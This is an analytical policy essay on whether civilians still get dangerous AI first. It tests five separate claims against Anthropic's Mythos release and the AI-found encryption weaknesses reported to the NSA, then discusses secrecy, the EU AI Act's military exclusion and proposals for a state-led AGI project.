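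## When it stops being useful to say that civilians get dangerous AI first

If military officials made most of a lab's decisions about training and release, its civilian researchers could still be the first to discover a dangerous capability. It would then be true in one sense that civilians get dangerous AI first, but outsiders would learn very little from that premise. Whether it is still useful depends on what people expect to learn from it.

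### Five claims in one premise

The claim that civilians get dangerous AI first may mean any of five things. "Civilian" here means anyone outside the armed forces and intelligence agencies, including officials such as the commerce secretary.

| Claim | What it says | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Civilians find the capability before any military or intelligence programme does | A record of an earlier military discovery |
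| Knowledge | Civilians outside the lab learn of it no later than the military | A private briefing for a military or intelligence agency before the public hears |
| Use | Civilians outside the lab can use it no later than the military | A military user who gets access first |
| Release | Civilians decide who gets it and when | A military body that orders, blocks or delays a release |
| Checking | People without clearances or ties to the lab can test the lab's statements about it | A finding that only lab staff and officials can examine |

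The discovery claim is the hardest to disprove, because the evidence can stay secret for decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the same encryption system that three MIT researchers published in 1977 as RSA. GCHQ revealed this only in 1997, so for twenty years people without access to classified work had good reason to believe, wrongly, that civilians had discovered it first.

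A product launch used to settle most of these questions at once. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of leading models only when companies announced them or chose to tell officials earlier. OpenAI's o3 roughly followed this pattern. The public could use it in April 2025, and Los Alamos received a copy in May.

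### Two sequences of dates

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. News of the model leaked by accident on 26 March, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Anthropic announced it on 7 April, when about 50 partner organisations had access. Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

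It is less clear when the government got access. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), an Anthropic official said the company had briefed senior people across the government before any release outside the company. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that on 16 April the White House was still discussing how to deploy Mythos inside the federal government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using it. The public got Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos 5, on 9 June, and the Commerce Department had it withdrawn on 12 June.

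The encryption sequence has fewer firm dates. Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months". VandeHei traces the private talks between the labs and the government back to the summer. The public heard from the government on 2 December and from the two companies on 5 December.

### Which claims held

| Claim | Mythos | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Held, on the public evidence | Unknown |
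| Knowledge | Failed against the government as a whole, unknown against the military | Failed |
| Use | Unknown for the private partners, failed for the public | Unknown for the NSA; the public has no access |
| Release | Held, but the decision passed from the company to Commerce | Unclear |
| Checking | Partly held | Failed |

For Mythos, the knowledge claim depends on whom Anthropic briefed and when. A company official told Nextgov that Anthropic had briefed CISA and CAISI, both civilian agencies, and indicated that there were others. If the NSA was one of them, an intelligence agency knew the model's full abilities before the public did. The briefings may also have come after the leak of 26 March, in which case some members of the public knew the model existed before officials did.

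The NSA was using Mythos at least 51 days before the public could use Fable 5, whereas a year earlier the public had used o3 before Los Alamos did. Anthropic caused this reversal by holding Mythos back, and no official is known to have asked it to. Private partners also got access before the public. *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA was one of about 40 organisations with access, so it may have started on the same day as the companies. Anthropic's report of 7 April took into account test results from government bodies it did not name, so some of the government had used the model even earlier.

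In April, Anthropic decided by itself to keep Mythos from the public, though its safety policy did not require it to. By 12 June, the commerce secretary was making that decision for the next models. Civilians made the decision both times, so the release claim held, but a narrower claim that companies decide would have been false by June.

In the encryption case, the NSA heard about the labs' progress at least ten weeks before the public did, assuming the talks began as late as the last day of summer. The specific weaknesses may have come up later in the talks, but the companies say they reported them promptly, and the public learned of them only from the government's announcement.

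Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA found the weaknesses before the labs did. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and the last American codebreaking successes with a detailed public record date from the Second World War. VandeHei writes that the labs' progress "spooked" the NSA. This is weak evidence either way, because the agency would be alarmed whether it had never seen the weaknesses or had exploited them for years and now expected others to find them.

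It is also unclear who controlled the release. The companies consulted the government about what to disclose, the government made the announcement first, and the NSA had reportedly asked for a pause in the research. No public document shows that the NSA could have stopped the companies from publishing.

The checking claim failed because the NSA did not specify which systems were affected, as *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reported. Cryptographers had to guess from indirect evidence. According to Matishak and Martin, in its guidance the NSA tells operators of sensitive systems to remove several encryption methods but does not say that anyone has broken them. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the list of methods that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs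 no quantum computer. He may be right, but he can't test his guess against the labs' results.

### The case for keeping the premise

The first argument for keeping the premise is that a leading model needs things that an army can't easily hide or buy. Belfield says frontier training depends on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. On the trends he saw in 2024, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of AI chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading lab, adds people and customers. A handful of researchers can determine whether a lab leads or follows, and many of them are rich enough to leave if they dislike the work. A secret programme would also lack the ordinary users whose feedback improves the next model.

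The second argument is that military users are behind even with the models they can buy. An official told DefenseScoop's reporter, Vincent, that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems. Vincent reports that the official couldn't build AI agents at work at all. Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos say that neither the national laboratories nor the rest of the defence establishment has enough AI work under way to avoid strategic surprise. They contrast this with most of the past 80 years, when the United States was often the first to make disruptive breakthroughs.

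This supports the discovery claim well, at least for new leading models. It supports the use claim less well, because the official was comparing Claude with an unclassified office platform, and by then the NSA had been using Mythos for months. Some parts of the Pentagon can be far behind the public while others are ahead of it.

The argument from infrastructure also applies only to training. An agency that already has a copy of a good model can run it on much smaller machines to look for discoveries. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, the problem behind RSA, in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most of those algorithms would be useless, but the search would not need a new power station. An intelligence agency could therefore be the first to discover something dangerous with a model that a company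 built.

### The case that the premise is empty

The opposing view is that the place of discovery stops mattering once the state has first access and a veto. For example, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published their results within weeks. By the end of 1942, the US Army was running a secret project to build a bomb. In 1939, nobody could have predicted who would control the weapon from the fact that civilians had discovered fission first.

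On this view, the same could happen to a frontier lab without a change of ownership. Suppose the NSA received every leading model before anyone else and no model went on sale without its consent. The company would still employ the researchers, as a company employs the staff at Livermore, but it would not decide what happened to their discoveries. If people were relying on civilians getting dangerous AI first for early warning, the company could tell them nothing until the NSA agreed.

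Recent events offer some support. The June executive order provides for government access before release, the Commerce Department has shown that it can withdraw a model, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

However, the public evidence doesn't show that the NSA has both powers. Its early access is officially voluntary, and the only binding veto on record came from a civilian department. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

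The premise would also keep some value if the NSA did have both powers, because a congressional committee could still use it to decide whose documents to demand, and a journalist could use it to decide which former employees to call. It would be fair to call the premise "nearly useless for early warning", but "empty" is too strong.

### The case for splitting it up

A third view is that the premise always combined five separate claims, and that people should state the one they mean. They seldom had to while launches were public, because a company that put its best model on a website usually made all five true. Now that labs have started to hold back models and findings, the claims are no longer always true together. This can happen without military control, as it did when Anthropic made its own decision about Mythos.

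Separating the claims also makes it easier to see what evidence would refute each one. A declassified NSA paper on the encryption weaknesses would refute the discovery claim but would have no bearing on who may release Fable 5. Proof that the NSA had blocked a model would refute the release claim, even if civilians had made every important discovery.

The main objection is that the claims are linked, so treating them separately could hide a trend. A military veto over releases would usually mean that the military also knew about the models first, since it could hardly veto a model it didn't know about. But an agency can be briefed on a model without having any power to act on the briefing. Both Mythos and the encryption findings are closer to a briefing than to a proven veto.

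The premise that civilians get dangerous AI first combines several claims, which are best judged separately. Its supporters are probably right that companies still build the most capable models, but as critics point out, that is little evidence of who controls them. The premise becomes misleading when someone cites civilian discovery to defend a policy that depends on one of the other claims, such as leaving safety to outside testers.

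### Why public silence proves little

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified version with capabilities that the public can't see or measure. There is little public evidence for such a split. Since the paper appeared in March, the Pentagon has kept buying the leading labs' models, which it would need less if it already had better ones. But there would also be little public evidence if the classified version existed and its owners hid it carefully.

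A short calculation shows how much silence is worth. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a classified programme is ahead of the companies, and that the public certainly hears nothing if there is no such programme. Suppose also that a real programme would stay hidden half the time. In 1,000 imagined cases, 100 have a programme, and 50 of those stay hidden. The other 900 have none and are all silent. Of the 950 silent cases, 50 have a programme:

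(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 5.3 per cent

Silence has cut the chance nearly in half. Now suppose that a real programme would stay hidden 95 per cent of the time:

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.095 ÷ 0.995 = 9.5 per cent

The chance has barely moved. The 10 per cent is only an illustration, but the change is also small from other starting points. Someone who started at 30 per cent would still be at about 29 per cent if programmes stay hidden 95 per cent of the time.

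Public silence is fairly good evidence against a large secret training programme, but almost no evidence against a secret discovery. A rival to the leading labs' models would probably be hard to hide for long, because of the chips, electricity and researchers it would need. A small team using an existing model to break codes could stay hidden almost indefinitely. Mythos leaked 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it. The talks about encryption stayed secret for months, although they involved at least three companies and two government bodies. GCHQ kept Cocks' discovery secret for 24 years.

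Waiting longer helps, but slowly. If a programme had a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, ten years without exposure would lower the 10 per cent to about 6 per cent, and by then the models in question would be long out of date.

Statements from insiders have a similar problem. Generous and colleagues warn that a lack of public disclosure "should not provide comfort", because other countries would hide any breakthrough that gave them an advantage. They also say their own side is behind. They probably believe it, but they were arguing for a much larger effort at the national laboratories, and people with clearances could not have announced a secret American lead in a public paper.

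Silence can be a warning when it comes from people who used to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it. A frontier lab's sudden silence on a subject could be a similar warning. Outsiders can learn much less from the NSA's silence about its codebreaking, because the agency has never published much on the subject.

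### What depends on the answer

Public safety reports are useful only if they cover a lab's most capable models. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its staff had been using the model for six weeks, but the strongest model in its latest public Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6. The company then published a long report on Mythos, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale. It was under no evident pressure to do so, and another lab might not publish such a report.

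Readers may also learn little about a military version from a report on a commercial model. Anthropic tested Mythos mostly with its safeguards in place, but also has a "helpful only" version without them. A model trained to refuse fewer military requests would be somewhere between those two versions, so the published results might not apply to it.

One reason it is useful to say that civilians get dangerous AI first is that people without clearances can check it. Anthropic let outside groups, some of them governmental, test Mythos for dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control. Anthropic chose the testers, which is a weakness, but at least some could work without clearances. If a lab trained its next model on a classified network, only testers with clearances could examine it, and they would need permission to publish what they found.

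Classification would also raise the risks for whistleblowers. An employee who tells a reporter about a dangerous commercial model risks being sued and losing their career, but one who discloses classified information also risks prison. Employees can lawfully report classified information to inspectors general or the intelligence committees of Congress, for example, but the people who receive those reports must keep them secret too. A law that protects employees of AI companies would therefore protect them less as more of their work became classified.

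Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The exclusion applies to any kind of organisation, so it covers a private lab's targeting system as well as an army's. It doesn't cover systems with both military and civilian uses, and a military system comes under the Act if someone later uses it for another purpose, such as police work.

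The word "exclusively" in the Act's military exclusion gives the public a good deal of protection for now. A lab that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must meet the Act's requirements for that model, even if it also supplies an army, but its separate military products are exempt. If the lab's best models were all military versions, European regulators would examine only its older or weaker ones. Even without the exclusion, they would probably have little power over a model the lab never offered in Europe.

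### What proposals for a state-led project assume

Some researchers have considered a project in which the government itself builds the most advanced AI. These proposals generally start from the premise that companies are ahead, and would deliberately end that lead.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project. It assumes that the government could centralise the work, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act to take over so much computing power that private labs could no longer train leading models. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that experts dispute whether this would be feasible. One argument for state involvement is that, without official help, a company may be unable to stop a hostile government from stealing its model weights.

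She expects the technical teams to notice a danger first and worries that the news would not reach their leaders in time. She therefore proposes reports at regular intervals, each time computing power increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. For emergencies, she suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, a system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

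Most of her other safeguards are internal substitutes for outside scrutiny. An audit team would do some of the work of independent testers, and employees who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously. A board of technical experts could refuse permission to train a new model.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He thinks this would be more legitimate and less threatening to other countries than a purely national effort. He assumes that progress will continue to depend on vast computing power, which governments can detect and control through the few companies that make advanced chips. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms let a small group train a leading model.

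jhallard challenges the assumption that a state can take over a lab and keep its lead. In his imagined example, the government forces Anthropic to remove a model's refusals. Senior researchers leave, investors lose confidence, and officials end up controlling a company that has fallen behind. This outcome depends on the researchers and customers having another lab to go to. If the government absorbed every American lab at once, as a centralised project might, they would have fewer alternatives, though researchers could still retire or move abroad.

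Neither Hastings-Woodhouse's auditors nor her board would restore the checking claim, because they would work inside the project and probably under its secrecy rules. Congress would give the board its legal authority, so a few members of Congress with access to secret information might be the only outsiders able to find out whether the board was doing its job.
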